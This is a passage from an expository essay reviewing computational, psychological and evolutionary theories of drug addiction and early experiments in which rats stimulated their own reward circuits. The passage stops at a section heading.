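Another test avoids this problem. If the error can't fall below D, a rat should be unable to learn that a drug reward has become smaller than it expected. Marks and colleagues examined this with cocaine in 2010. *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids* (Lehmann, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports that rats do press a lever less when the drug reward is smaller than expected. Redish's rule doesn't seem to allow this, however small the surge.

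Lehmann and colleagues also measured the responses of dopamine neurons. If the value of a drug keeps climbing, these neurons should respond more and more strongly to a cue for the drug, eventually more than to cues for food and water. The researchers trained rats with one tone that came before sugar water, one that came with an infusion of the opioid remifentanil, and one that signaled neither. In a separate test, the rats worked harder for remifentanil than for sugar. Yet in 21 dopamine neurons, the responses to the two reward cues did not differ significantly.

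In a further experiment, one sound signaled water and another signaled the same water plus the opioid remifentanil. Rats with experience of the drug were quicker to go to the correct port when they heard the drug's sound. Their dopamine neurons responded slightly more to that sound than to the other, but so did those of rats that had received only saline instead of the drug. The neurons of the drug-experienced rats responded much more than those of the saline rats to the lever, the cues for both rewards, and the water itself. One drug-experienced rat showed no special interest in the drug cue, and its neurons responded like those of rats that had never had the drug.

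The experiments were small, with seven and five drug-exposed rats. The researchers did not swap the sounds between rewards, so one sound may have been more striking than another. They also recorded neurons firing, not dopamine release, and the two can differ. But the result fits the blocking experiments and suggests that opioids strengthen the response to rewards in general, while something else directs the animal toward the drug.

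The surge may not drive learning as Redish assumed, partly because of its timing. Food produces a sharp burst of dopamine when it arrives, but the dopamine from a drug comes late and lasts for tens of seconds or minutes. A signal this late and prolonged may be a poor guide to which cue predicted the drug.

### Two repairs to the model

In *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction* (Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues, 2009), the drug's value stops growing because the brain measures every reward against a baseline. The new rule is

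error = max(usual error + D, D) − baseline.

The baseline starts as the average of recent rewards. Each dose raises it slightly above that average, and it falls only slowly when the animal lives on natural rewards. Once the baseline reaches D, a fully expected dose produces no error. The drug's value then stops rising, and the animal learns nothing about a new cue, so blocking occurs.

The same baseline applies to all other rewards, which Dezfouli and colleagues think explains why heavy users get less from ordinary ones. A higher baseline also makes them impatient, because it is subtracted for every step they wait. Suppose someone can have a reward of 5 after one step or 10 after four steps. With a baseline of 1, waiting is better, because the larger reward is worth 10 − 4 = 6 and the quick one 5 − 1 = 4. With a baseline of 2, the quick reward is better, because it is worth 5 − 2 = 3 and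 the larger one 10 − 8 = 2.

Even after the repair, the model predicts that an animal will value a drug slightly more when its first dose is immediately followed by a terrible experience. If that experience is worth −10, the usual error is 1 − 10 = −9, so the "max" picks D instead, and the drug's value rises. Dezfouli and colleagues admitted that this prediction was questionable and suggested replacing the maximum with a softer kind of average. Their model also has trouble explaining relapse, because the drug's cues lose their value when they repeatedly appear without the drug, and nothing in the model can restore it.

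Keramati and Gutkin (2013), in *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit*, start from the fact that people plan at several levels. Making tea, for example, involves boiling water, which involves filling a kettle, which involves particular hand movements. In their model, each level learns partly from the level above through a dopamine signal, and the drug adds D to that signal at every step down.

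Suppose taking a drug brings a reward of 10 and a punishment of 16, so its true value is −6. If decisions involve five levels, from the overall plan down to the habits that carry it out, and the drug adds 3 at each step down, the values are −6, −3, 0, 3 and 6. The person correctly judges that taking the drug is a bad plan, but the habits for taking it have a strongly positive value. Food adds nothing on the way down, so its value is the same at all five levels.

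In the model, plans control behavior early on and habits take over with practice. Punishment can therefore get a new user to stop before the habits form, but it doesn't work on someone who has used the drug for years. Each level's value is finite, so blocking occurs after long training. But Keramati and Gutkin predict that after moderate training, there will be no learning about an added cue at the level of plans, while learning about it continues at the level of habits.

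The best evidence for the model comes from experiments by Ingo Willuhn and colleagues on rats that took cocaine for three weeks. Cues for the drug soon caused dopamine release in the ventral striatum, which the model links to plans. Release in the dorsolateral striatum, which the model links to habits, appeared only after much more training. It did not appear if the researchers had damaged the ventral striatum on the same side of the brain, which is consistent with a signal passing from one region to the other. But the rats had not taken cocaine long enough to become insensitive to punishment, so the experiments don't show that this signal makes drug use compulsive.

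### Wanting that grows without liking

Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed in 1993 that drugs change how strongly the brain reacts to what it has already learned, whereas in Redish's model they change what an animal learns. Robinson and Berridge restate their theory and answer its critics in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024).

According to this argument, repeated doses of a drug, spaced apart, can make the dopamine system react more strongly, an effect called sensitization that lasts for months or years. Because dopamine produces wanting and not liking, a sensitized person will want the drug more without enjoying it more. The extra wanting comes in bursts, mostly when the person meets something they associate with the drug or vividly imagines taking it.

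The pattern of use seems to matter as well as the amount. Rats that take cocaine in short binges separated by pauses become more sensitized, and behave more like addicts, than rats that can take it for six hours or more at a time. Redish's rule doesn't explain this because it includes the number of doses but not the gaps between them.

Some of the best human evidence comes from patients with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons. Doctors treat it with drugs that replace or imitate dopamine. Without medication, these patients are less likely than other people to develop addictions. On drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors, as many as 45 percent may develop strong new urges, such as to gamble, shop or binge on food. Some patients take far more of the drug L-dopa than their doctors prescribe, and visit several neurologists to get it. They don't seem to like it any more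 than other patients do. The more dopamine L-dopa released in their brains, the more they said they wanted it, but dopamine release was not linked to how much they liked it.

A study that followed drinkers for ten years found a similar split between wanting and liking. Among those who developed alcohol use disorder, desire for alcohol rose while enjoyment of it stayed high and steady. Robinson and Berridge say their theory requires only that wanting grow faster than liking. Critics have sometimes thought it also requires pleasure to fade, and Robinson and Berridge accept some of the blame because a figure in their original paper showed liking in decline.

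People may want a drug without being aware of it. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said that both buttons were worthless and that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

Brain scans are the weakest evidence for the theory. If it is right, the dopamine system of an addicted person should react more strongly to drugs and their cues, and many scans do show this. Others show less dopamine release than normal, or fewer of one type of dopamine receptor. Robinson and Berridge reply that a scanner is an unfamiliar place where nobody expects to get drugs, and that sensitization often appears only where the person usually takes them. Cocaine users did show the stronger response when researchers let them prepare the drug with their own equipment, but not when the equipment was missing,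 which is fair evidence for the reply. Still, the setting can be used to explain away almost any negative result unless researchers decide beforehand which settings should count.

Opioids are a disputed case for the incentive-sensitization theory, because some researchers argue that people and animals can use them without the dopamine systems the theory depends on. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) argue that it can, though they concede that this is controversial. The experiments by Lehmann and colleagues partly support them, because opioids left dopamine neurons more reactive. But the neurons also reacted more to water, and the theory has to explain why the extra wanting is directed at the drug. Robinson and Berridge think learned associations direct it there. In these rats, whatever made the drug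 cue special did not show up in the firing of the dopamine neurons.

### Withdrawal and a set point that moves

For much of the twentieth century, the usual explanation of addiction was that people start taking a drug because it feels good and continue because stopping feels bad. According to the opponent-process theory, the brain responds to each pleasant effect with an unpleasant one that brings mood back to normal. With repeated use, the unpleasant response grows stronger and lasts longer, so the user gets less pleasure from each dose and feels worse between doses. Since the 1990s, George Koob and his colleagues have linked the unpleasant response to stress chemicals in the brain, especially corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF).

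The formula that treats reward as the closing of a gap shows how this could work. Suppose discomfort is the square of a person's distance from their set point, and a dose moves them up by 2 units. If they start at the set point, the dose makes them worse off. But if heavy use has raised the set point by 5, the same dose reduces their discomfort from 25 to 9, a reward of 16. Without the drug, they remain 5 units below the set point until it comes down.

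Serge Ahmed and Koob found evidence for such a shift in rats. They measured the rats' reward threshold, which is roughly how strong a reward has to be to activate the brain's reward system. The threshold did not change when rats had limited access to cocaine, but it rose steadily when they had extended access. Dezfouli and colleagues based their rising baseline on this finding.

Rats also regulate how much cocaine they have in their bodies. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* (Manu, 2025) describes experiments by Andrew Norman and Vladimir Tsibulsky in which rats worked for cocaine only while its level was between a lower and an upper threshold. When the doses were larger, the rats waited longer between them. Under a simple learning rule, a larger reward should have made them work faster.

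The main difficulty for Koob's theory is that many people complete detoxification, feel normal, and relapse months later, long after withdrawal has ended. Cocaine is highly addictive, yet users studied for 28 days after they stopped had fairly mild, short-lived withdrawal symptoms and no lasting disturbance of mood. Robinson and Berridge, longstanding opponents of the theory, also question the role of CRF. Food can trigger its release in the amygdala without distress, and rats sometimes seek out stimulation of CRF signals when the theory predicts they should avoid it.

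If the set point stayed high for years, the theory would explain relapse, but former users should then feel worse than other people for years, and many apparently don't. The theory better explains addiction to drugs that cause severe withdrawal, and addiction in people who were in distress before they took anything. Manu gives the example of a patient with chronic pain who takes opioids for an injured back and may come to rely on them to relieve low mood as well. Cues for the drug then become associated with both kinds of relief.

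### Habit

Finishing an apple can prompt a smoker to light a cigarette without noticing, and without considering the pleasure of smoking or the misery of going without. Barry Everitt, Trevor Robbins and others have argued that addiction develops as drug use turns from a deliberate choice into a habit of this kind, and as control passes from the ventral to the dorsal striatum. Psychologists usually test for a habit by making the outcome worthless and seeing whether the animal keeps performing the action.

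Vanderschuren and Everitt provided some of the best evidence in 2004. They taught rats to fear a signal by pairing it with a shock, then presented the signal while the rats were seeking cocaine. Rats with a short history of cocaine use stopped seeking the drug, but those with a long history carried on. Rats seeking sugar stopped even after long experience, so practice alone did not explain the difference.

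But a rat may carry on because it acts automatically or because it wants cocaine badly enough to ignore its fear, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The brain evidence is ambiguous in the same way. The dorsolateral striatum is involved in habits, but rats and mice will also work to have it stimulated, and damage to it makes reward cues less attractive. In people addicted to cocaine, the more dopamine a drug cue released there, the more they craved the drug.

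An addicted person's day is also hard to describe as a habit, because they may have to raise money, find a new dealer and negotiate a purchase, and these problems change from day to day. Robinson and Berridge add that ordinary habits are easy to interrupt. A smoker who notices he is smoking can put the cigarette out, and if he can't bring himself to, habit alone doesn't explain his smoking. Everitt and his colleagues have said that drug habits have a "Must Do!" quality, but if that quality is a strong urge, they are explaining drug use by wanting rather than by habit.

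Manu reviews brain imaging that supports the same conclusion. Stress, low mood and severe drug use can increase activity in circuits associated with habit, but the circuits for pursuing goals remain largely intact. Habit probably explains how people carry out familiar parts of drug use better than it explains why they go to such trouble to get the drug.

### Craving, relapse and harm

The theories overlap, and a single person could have a sensitized dopamine system, a raised set point and strong habits. But the theories make different predictions.

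| Account | Craving | Relapse after months without the drug | Continuing despite harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncancelled surge | Grows with the number of doses | Likely unless the cues have lost their value | The drug's value outgrows the cost |
| Sensitized wanting | Comes in bursts, set off by cues | Likely for years, even in people who feel well | Strong urges outweigh the expected harm |
| Withdrawal and set point | Strongest when the person feels worst | Likeliest early on or in distress | Relief now outweighs harm later |
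| Habit | Not needed | Old routines return in old settings | The action no longer depends on its result |

The timing of craving best separates these explanations. After rats stop taking cocaine, their drug-seeking increases over the following weeks, a pattern called the incubation of craving. Withdrawal eases over the same period, so it can't be the main cause. In Redish's rule, values change only when something happens, so weeks in which nothing happens should leave the drug's value unchanged. A habit might last through those weeks, but there is no obvious reason for it to strengthen.

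Robinson and Berridge's explanation is that heavy use also produces tolerance, which hides sensitization for a few days or weeks and then wears off. Rats with long daily access to cocaine show a sensitized dopamine response 30 days after their last dose, although earlier studies had failed to find one. Manu instead emphasizes memory and expectation. The two explanations are compatible, since a sensitized response needs a remembered cue to set it off.

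Craving also helps predict who will relapse. A recent meta-analysis found that each one-unit rise in measures of craving and response to cues was associated with more than double the odds of later drug use. A pure habit theory, in which craving plays no role, has trouble explaining this. But people sometimes relapse without noticing any craving, as we might expect from the cocaine users with the low-dose button. Manu adds that the desire to feel a drug's effects predicts relapse poorly, which counts against any theory that treats craving as the expectation of pleasure.

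Setting affects relapse as well. Patients often start using again soon after they go home from treatment, and they do better if they move somewhere they have never taken drugs. Sensitized wanting and habit both predict this, but withdrawal alone does not, because its discomfort would continue wherever the person went.

Many people, however, recover without treatment, and many who misuse drugs in their late teens or twenties stop by their thirties or forties. Manu takes this as evidence against the idea that addiction is compulsive. Robinson and Berridge reply that many of these people may never have become sensitized. They may be right, but the reply is weak unless researchers can measure sensitization before they know who recovers. Only 25 to 40 percent of people who try heroin become addicted, and researchers cannot yet use any of the theories to predict who will.

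All four accounts can explain why people continue despite harm, but they make different predictions about whether a large enough penalty or reward will still change people's behavior. People with severe dependence still respond to the size of an alternative reward, the wait for it, and the effort it takes, which they shouldn't if drug use were only a habit. Rats with long experience of methamphetamine or heroin will usually choose the company of another rat over the drug, and rats often prefer even modest food rewards to drugs. These choices are also hard to reconcile with the idea that a drug's value grows until it exceeds that of everything else.

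Manu concludes that addicted people make biased choices but keep control of them. Robinson and Berridge agree that addicted people respond to incentives, but still call the urge compulsive because a person may resist it many times and eventually give in. Suppose someone recovering from addiction meets ten strong temptations a day and has a 99 percent chance of resisting each one. On any one occasion, they will look fully in control. Their chance of getting through a 30-day month without giving in is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. Halving the number of temptations, perhaps by moving to a new neighborhood, would raise that chance to about 22 percent, even if the person got no better at resisting.

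## Whether addiction is a hijacked reward system

Neuroscientists often explain addiction by saying that drugs hijack the brain's reward system. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse and Kent Berridge gave an evolutionary version of this explanation in *Psychoactive drug use in evolutionary perspective* (1997). They argued that pure drugs and direct ways of taking them, such as injection, are new in evolutionary terms. An injected drug bypasses the senses and other systems that normally judge whether something is worth having. A drug that makes people feel good gives a false signal of a fitness benefit. The signal affects both liking and wanting, so people may keep taking a drug that no longer gives them any pleasure.

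The hypothesis claims that drugs produce reward in the brain without benefit, and that our ancestors didn't have to deal with such drugs. The historical claim is still popular. The addiction researcher Keith Humphreys told Stanford University (2025), "We've got an old brain in a new environment." Hagen, Roulette and Sullivan (2013), in *Explaining Human Recreational Use of ‘pesticides’*, complain that drug researchers treat this claim as a truism when they could test it.

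### Why drug reward is a puzzle

Nicotine, morphine and cocaine are poisons that plants make to stop animals from eating them. Sullivan, Hagen and Hammerstein (2008), in *Revealing the paradox of drug reward in human evolution*, describe experiments on wild tobacco. Plants engineered to make less nicotine lost three times as much leaf to herbivores as normal plants. Researchers treated other plants with a hormone that raises nicotine and other defenses. Where no animals attacked, the treated plants made 26 percent fewer seeds than untreated ones. Defenses that reduce seed production would hardly have lasted if they didn't work.

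People seek out plant poisons as drugs, even though neither a plant nor an animal that eats its leaves gains anything if the animal enjoys the poison. Sullivan and colleagues call this the paradox of drug reward.

The human liver suggests that our ancestors met such poisons all the time, so we probably can't resolve the paradox by supposing that the poisons were rare. A family of enzymes called cytochrome P450 breaks down over 90 percent of the drugs and other foreign chemicals that mammals take in. The family expanded after plants and animals moved onto land, about 400 million years ago. Genes that a species stops needing tend to decay, as the sweet receptor gene did in cats, but most people's P450 genes still work. Selection has evidently been removing mutations that change the enzymes. When one research team sequenced 11 of the genes in 93 people, it found only 27 percent as much variation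 at sites where a mutation would change the enzyme as at sites where it would not. For the main enzyme that breaks down nicotine, the figure was 8 percent.

This is good evidence that people kept eating toxic plants, but it is much less clear that they kept encountering drugs, because each enzyme handles many chemicals. Hagen and colleagues accept that nicotine is new to humans, since most wild tobaccos grow in the Americas, which people reached late. We can also infer little about how the brain will respond to a large dose from an enzyme that breaks down traces of poison in a leaf.

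Sullivan and colleagues also object to the hijacking theory using evidence from present-day drug use. People who try tobacco for the first time usually feel sick, so the body seems to recognize it as a poison rather than mistake it for a benefit. Sullivan and colleagues think theorists have drawn the wrong conclusion from heroin because it feels so good. A theory of drug use should explain smoking first, because smoking is far more common. In a 2004 American survey, 34 percent of people had used tobacco in the past year, compared with 0.2 percent who had used heroin.

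### A taste for small doses of poison

Hagen and colleagues propose that the brain evolved to regulate its intake of plant toxins. On their *neurotoxin regulation* model, people take small amounts of a toxin when the benefit exceeds the harm and otherwise avoid it. The main benefit they suggest is protection from parasitic worms, which nicotine can paralyze by acting on their nervous systems. Some farmers still deworm livestock with tobacco.

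Tobacco hornworms show how this could work. These caterpillars grow less well on food that contains nicotine, but nicotine is even worse for the young of wasps that lay eggs in them. A caterpillar that already has wasps inside it therefore does better with nicotine than without. Hagen, Blackwell and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Homo medicus* that our ancestors' need for such medicine grew when they began to eat more meat, about 2.6 million years ago, and caught more infections from animals. Nobody would have had to understand the treatment, just as people like salt without knowing what sodium does.

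The best human evidence comes from the Aka, foragers in the Congo Basin who smoke heavily and often have worms. The body turns nicotine into cotinine, and among 206 Aka men, those with more cotinine in their saliva had fewer worms. Researchers then gave some men a deworming drug and others a placebo. Two weeks later, the treated men had less cotinine, perhaps because they had less need to smoke. However, infections can slow the breakdown of drugs, so cotinine might have fallen even if the men smoked as much as before. Hagen also cautions, in Washington State University's *Medical marijuana*, that nobody has directly shown that nicotine kills worms in humans.

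Hagen and colleagues also point out that smokers adjust how they smoke to keep their blood nicotine fairly steady. That fits a regulating mechanism, but not necessarily one that evolved to deal with poisons. Too much nicotine makes people ill, so ordinary nausea could set the upper limit.

### Children, women and tobacco

Children love sugar, so their reward systems work. Hagen and colleagues argue that if drugs simply captured that system, children would take drugs when they could get them, but they hardly ever do. In an international sample of 85,052 people, users of tobacco, cannabis and cocaine reported almost no use before the age of 10, and nearly all had started by 20. Blood tests for nicotine exposure also suggest that young children rarely smoke. Among 5,932 American children aged 3 to 10, about a fifth of whom lived with a smoker, the highest cotinine level was 32 nanograms per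 milliliter, compared with about 100 in a typical smoker.

The regulation model attributes this to the harm plant toxins do to children. Nicotine disrupts brain growth, and small children eat nearly twice as much food per kilogram of body weight as adults, so on a wild diet they would already have consumed a lot of plant toxins. They are also more sensitive than adults to some bitter tastes, and they refuse unfamiliar food, especially vegetables.

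Adults keep cigarettes away from children, which might be enough to explain why few children smoke. So Hagen and colleagues looked at coffee, which few adults try to ban, and found that American children drink very little of it until adolescence. But children get about as much caffeine from soft drinks as adults do, probably because the sugar attracts them and hides the bitterness. The hijack hypothesis is about what a drug does once it reaches the brain, and if children reject coffee for its taste, the caffeine never gets there. This makes the age pattern a weak test of the hypothesis.

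The model also predicts that women should avoid nicotine more than men do during their childbearing years, because it can harm a fetus, and that the difference should shrink after menopause. *The low prevalence of female smoking in the developing world* (Hagen, Garfield and Sullivan, 2016) compared smoking rates across countries. About 3 percent of women smoke in developing countries and 17 percent in developed ones, while about 30 percent of men smoke in both. After adjusting for national income and gender equality, a birth rate one standard deviation higher, or roughly 1.6 more children per woman, was associated with a female smoking rate 23 to 42 percent lower. More women smoked in countries with greater gender equality. National averages can't show whether the women who avoid tobacco are the ones having children.

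*The Pleistocene transition to meat eating and the evolution of "recreational" drug use* (Hagen, 2025) reports survey data on 3.7 million people in 67 countries, in which pregnancy was associated with 16 percent lower odds of using tobacco and breastfeeding with 12 percent lower odds. *Tobacco Use Among 1 310 716 Women of Reproductive age* (Shukla, Kanaan and Siddiqi, 2021) reports that 0.69 percent of pregnant women smoked in 42 poorer countries, compared with 1.09 percent of other women. Both results are in the expected direction, but some pregnant or breastfeeding women will have quit because they were advised to, or hidden their smoking. Men in developing countries are also about ten times as likely to smoke as women, a far larger gap than pregnancy seems to produce.

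Evidence from particular societies is mixed. Roulette, in *Cultural models and gender differences in tobacco use among Congo Basin hunter-gatherers*, reports that Aka women smoke much less than the men, although nobody forbids them to smoke. The gap is even wider for cannabis, which 67 percent of Aka men and 6 percent of Aka women use (Medical Xpress, 2015). But among the Jenu Kuruba, former hunter-gatherers in south India, about 77 percent of women of childbearing age use tobacco, as many as men. Placek, Magnan and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of information about tobacco-related reproductive vs. general health risks*, showed 92 women, most of them Jenu Kuruba, a talk about either tobacco's harm to pregnancy or the diseases it causes later in life. The women had known little about the harm to pregnancy, so on the model the pregnancy talk should have affected them more, but it did not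 reduce their tobacco use any more than the other talk did.

Jill Becker and her colleagues study what happens after drug use begins. Women tend to move from first use to dependence faster than men, and female rats learn to take cocaine faster than males. Hagen and colleagues see no conflict with their own account, because it is about who starts using drugs. But this also limits how much it can explain about addiction. An aversion to poison could explain why most people never smoke, and the reward system could still go wrong in those who do.

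### Alcohol in the forest

Alcohol is a different case because yeasts make it from the sugar in ripe fruit, whereas plants don't make it as a poison. The biologist Robert Dudley's "drunken monkey" hypothesis is that the smell and taste of alcohol served our fruit-eating ancestors as a proxy for sugar, leading them to calories, and that people inherited the attraction.

Maro, Sandel and colleagues (2025), in *Ethanol ingestion via frugivory in wild chimpanzees*, measured the alcohol in about 500 fruits from about 20 species that chimpanzees eat in Uganda and Côte d'Ivoire. The average, weighted by how long the animals spend eating each species, was 0.32 percent alcohol by weight in Uganda and 0.31 percent in Côte d'Ivoire. A chimpanzee eats about 4.5 kilograms of fruit a day, which would give it 14 grams of alcohol. Adjusted for body weight, that is equivalent to more than two standard drinks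 for a 70-kilogram person.

The 14-gram estimate combines fruit from some years with diets and body weights from older studies. The researchers also measured alcohol by a different method in each field season. They may have picked up fruit that the chimpanzees had passed over, which would make the estimate too low if the animals like alcohol and too high if they avoid it.

*Chimps' taste for fermented fruit hints at the origins of humans' love* (Michigan Public, 2026) describes Maro's return to Uganda in late summer 2025 to collect chimpanzee urine. Of 20 samples, 17 tested positive for a chemical that the body makes from alcohol. The chimpanzees had been gorging on star apples, which contained only about 0.09 percent alcohol, and Smithsonian Magazine says they may have eaten 10 pounds in a day. That would supply about 4 grams of alcohol, less than a third of the earlier estimate. Wild chimpanzees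 therefore do consume alcohol, but the amount probably varies a great deal with the alcohol content of the fruit, and nobody knows whether they feel its effects.

Genetic evidence suggests this exposure to alcohol is old. Humans, chimpanzees and gorillas share a mutation that makes one alcohol-digesting enzyme forty times more efficient. *Fermented fruits* (2025) links this mutation to the African apes' habit of eating fallen fruit. The East Asian variants that make drinking unpleasant are far more recent, so alcohol seems to have exerted selection pressure both before and after people learned to brew it.

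An old substance can still come in a new strength. The table gives the amount of each item that contains 14 grams of alcohol.

| Item | Alcohol content | Amount containing 14 grams |
|---|---|---|
| Star apples, Uganda, 2025 | 0.09% by weight | 15.6 kg |
| Average chimpanzee fruit, Uganda | 0.32% by weight | 4.4 kg |
| Beer | 5% by volume | 355 ml |
| Wine | 12% by volume | 148 ml |
| Vodka | 40% by volume | 44 ml |

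A chimpanzee's stomach limits how much alcohol it can get from fruit. Maro and colleagues calculate that it would have to eat about 75 ripe figs in one sitting to get 10 grams. A person can drink more than that in a few seconds without getting full.

### Old drugs in new forms

Defenders of the hijack hypothesis can make a similar argument about other drugs, since people have chewed coca leaves for thousands of years but crack cocaine is recent. Sullivan and colleagues reply that the wild tobaccos people first used generally contained more nicotine than the tobacco in today's cigarettes. They add that traditional users also had ways to absorb drugs quickly. Chewers often mix leaves with an alkali such as lime, which helps the drug pass through the lining of the mouth. Sullivan and colleagues find it plausible that people have used such simple methods for more than 100,000 years.

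That would be about 4,000 generations, probably long enough for selection to act if the habit affected how many children people had. But the idea is only plausible, because chewed leaves rarely survive for archaeologists to find.

Speed also weakens their argument that the liver's defenses suggest a long history with plant poisons. A swallowed drug passes through the liver before it reaches the brain, and the P450 enzymes destroy part of it on the way. Injected or smoked drugs reach the brain before they pass through the liver, so they avoid this defense. According to *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (Lenoir, Serre and colleagues, 2007), the chemical effects of injected cocaine in the brain peak within 4 to 20 seconds. Chewed leaves act much more slowly, and animals learn best from rewards that quickly follow an action.

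Drugs vary in how new they are in evolutionary terms. Injected heroin is about as new as a drug can be, while chewed tobacco and weak beer are much less new.

### When rats can have something else

When Lenoir and colleagues let rats choose between cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, 94 percent of rats across the experiments preferred saccharin. If drugs overpower natural rewards, the rats should have chosen cocaine. Most laboratory studies have offered rats a drug or nothing. Here, 43 rats could press one lever for an injection of cocaine or another for 20 seconds of the sweetened water. Each day they tried both levers twice and then made eight choices, and could have only one reward each time. They clearly preferred saccharin from the second day.

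The researchers then tried to reverse the result. They raised the dose of cocaine sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions. They delayed the saccharin by up to 18 seconds, and in another test they required eight presses instead of two for either reward. The rats still preferred saccharin. Eleven rats had first had access to cocaine for six hours a day for three weeks, and their intake had risen from 7 to 26 milligrams a day. They also preferred saccharin, and none of them came to prefer cocaine.

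Saccharin is an odd example of a natural reward, since it tastes sweet but provides no calories. Lenoir and colleagues suggest that very sweet food may be addictive because sweet receptors evolved where sugar was scarce. But the rats also preferred water with 4 percent sugar to cocaine. Most fruit juice contains more sugar than that, so a fairly natural sweetness was enough for the rats to prefer it.

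Some drugs fare better against other rewards. Lehmann's rats worked harder for remifentanil than for sugar water, though rats usually choose another rat's company even over heroin. The experiments show that how much of a drug an animal takes depends heavily on what else it can have. They don't show that cocaine is harmless or only weakly rewarding, since the same rats took more and more of it when they had nothing else.

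People have many alternatives to heroin, and most who try it don't become addicted, so the drug doesn't take control of every brain it enters. The share who do become addicted is still alarming, and we can't infer from it what would happen to everyone else, because people who try heroin are not a random sample.

It is easy to underestimate how many people recover from addiction, because those who stay addicted longer make up a disproportionate share of the people addicted at any given time. Suppose that 100 people become addicted every year, of whom 80 recover after two years and 20 remain addicted for thirty. At any given time, there will be 80 × 2 = 160 people in the first group and 20 × 30 = 600 in the second. A doctor who treats a cross-section of them will find that 79 percent are long-term cases, even though 80 percent of the people who become addicted recover after two years. These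 numbers are invented, but the same bias arises wherever some people stay addicted much longer than others, and it would make addiction look more like a permanent takeover than it usually is.

### What "hijacked" gets right

Drugs act directly on the brain's reward system and can make people want something that does them no good. "Hijacked" describes this well, particularly for pure drugs that reach the brain quickly. But the word overstates the loss of control, because rats and people with long histories of drug use still respond to the alternatives available to them. It also obscures the differences between drugs. Cocaine raises dopamine when there is no benefit to signal, alcohol may be a cue that once indicated sugar and is now a hundred times stronger, and nicotine makes most new users sick.

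Even critics of the hijacking hypothesis accept that drug seeking may be mismatched to modern conditions. Sullivan and Hagen (2002), in *Psychotropic substance-seeking*, say that it may have helped our ancestors even if it doesn't help us. If tobacco once did more good than harm by killing parasitic worms, a smoker in a rich country with clean water now gets the harm without that benefit. The taste for tobacco would then be outdated, like a taste for sugar that evolved when sugar was scarce, but the pleasure need not have been a false signal originally.

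The two explanations imply different treatments. If addiction comes from a false reward, doctors should try to block that reward, as many addiction drugs are designed to do. Hagen and colleagues suggest also strengthening the body's defenses against poison. Disulfiram already does something similar for alcohol, but only while the patient keeps taking it.

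## What happens when animals and people stimulate their own reward circuits

Drugs reach the reward system through the blood and affect much of the rest of the brain, but an electrode can act on it far more directly. Since the 1950s, researchers have given rats, mice and some patients a way to stimulate their own reward circuits. These experiments come closest to testing wireheading in animals.

### A misplaced electrode

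In 1953 James Olds, a psychologist who had recently come to Montreal, wanted to stimulate a part of the rat midbrain involved in arousal. Peter Milner, a graduate student, taught him how to implant the electrode. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, recounts that on Olds's first attempt the electrode tip landed far from its target, in the forebrain. Olds put the rat on a table and switched on the current when it was in a particular spot, such as a corner. The rat kept going back there. When Olds chose a different spot, the rat went to that one instead.

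Other researchers had stimulated the same regions for years. In 1936 Erna and Frederic Gibbs tested more than 400 sites in the brains of cats and found three where the current made them purr. All three were in the area where Olds later found that rats pressed the lever fastest for stimulation. Norgren, a former student of Olds, thinks earlier researchers missed the effect because they were physiologists and weren't looking for learning.

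Olds and Milner then built a box with a lever that let the rats switch on the current themselves, and published their results in 1954. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports that with no current, a rat pressed the lever about 25 times in its first hour, mostly by accident. With a rewarding current it pressed at least 200 times, and at the best sites rats reached 5,000 or even 7,000 presses an hour. Olds also tried to sample the midbrain and forebrain at random with 76 electrodes. At 36 sites rats pressed for more, at 11 they avoided the lever, and at the other 29 the current had no clear effect.

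Some of Olds's colleagues doubted that the rats were seeking a reward. The current might just excite them, so that they kept hitting the large pedal in their small box whatever they were trying to do. Or each shock might leave something like an itch, which the next one relieved. Olds answered both objections by having rats run a maze to reach the current. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on day one, about 50 on day two, 30 on day three and 12 on day four. A rat that was merely excited would not learn a maze, and these rats had received no current since the day before, so they had no fresh itch to relieve.

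Olds measured the strength of the reward with an electrified grid. A rat could stimulate its brain three times at one lever, then had to cross the grid to get three more stimulations at another. Olds raised the shock until the rat would no longer cross. Well-fed rats tolerated more shock for brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food did for a meal. His later essay *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* puts the difference at four times as much shock.

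One famous rat pressed a lever to stimulate its hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps control hunger and thirst. It pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then carried on at the same rate. A rat with an electrode further forward pressed 1,000 times when it had the current for one hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in total when it had the current for 24 hours. The first rat's behavior was therefore typical of hypothalamic electrodes, but not of brain stimulation in general.

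Bodily state still mattered at some electrode sites, where some rats pressed more when they were hungry. Olds castrated another rat and then varied its testosterone with injections. The rat worked for a current of 15 microamperes when its testosterone was high, but ignored 55 microamperes when its testosterone was low. These electrodes seem to have reached circuits that the body's needs still regulate, so Cabanac's alliesthesia can apply even to direct brain stimulation.

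### A reward that relieves no need

Most psychologists of the time believed that a reward always relieves some need or discomfort. That theory did not easily explain why well-fed rats would cross a painful grid for an electric current. Margules and Olds (1962) then reported, in *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats*, that every rat that ate when the experimenters turned on the current also pressed for that current at a high rate. If the current made the rats hungry, the theory implied that it should have been a punishment.

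Keramati and Gutkin's formula, which defines reward as a fall in the body's distance from its set point, has a similar problem. The current adds no food or water, so it doesn't bring the body closer to that point. It might make the brain expect nourishment, as saccharin does, but then a well-fed rat should dislike it, because the formula gives negative reward to anything that seems to overfill the body. Instead, the current seems to act as the reward signal itself, at least in the hypothalamus.

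Shizgal points out in *Brain Stimulation Reward* that the current bypasses taste, smell and touch, and that nothing builds up in the body as the animal presses. This may also be why pressing goes on for so long. Sugar in a rat's gut reduces the appeal of more sugar much more than the appeal of stimulation. Yet the brain evidently compares the two on one scale, because the current competes with sweet and salty drinks and also adds to their appeal.

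### Did the rats starve?

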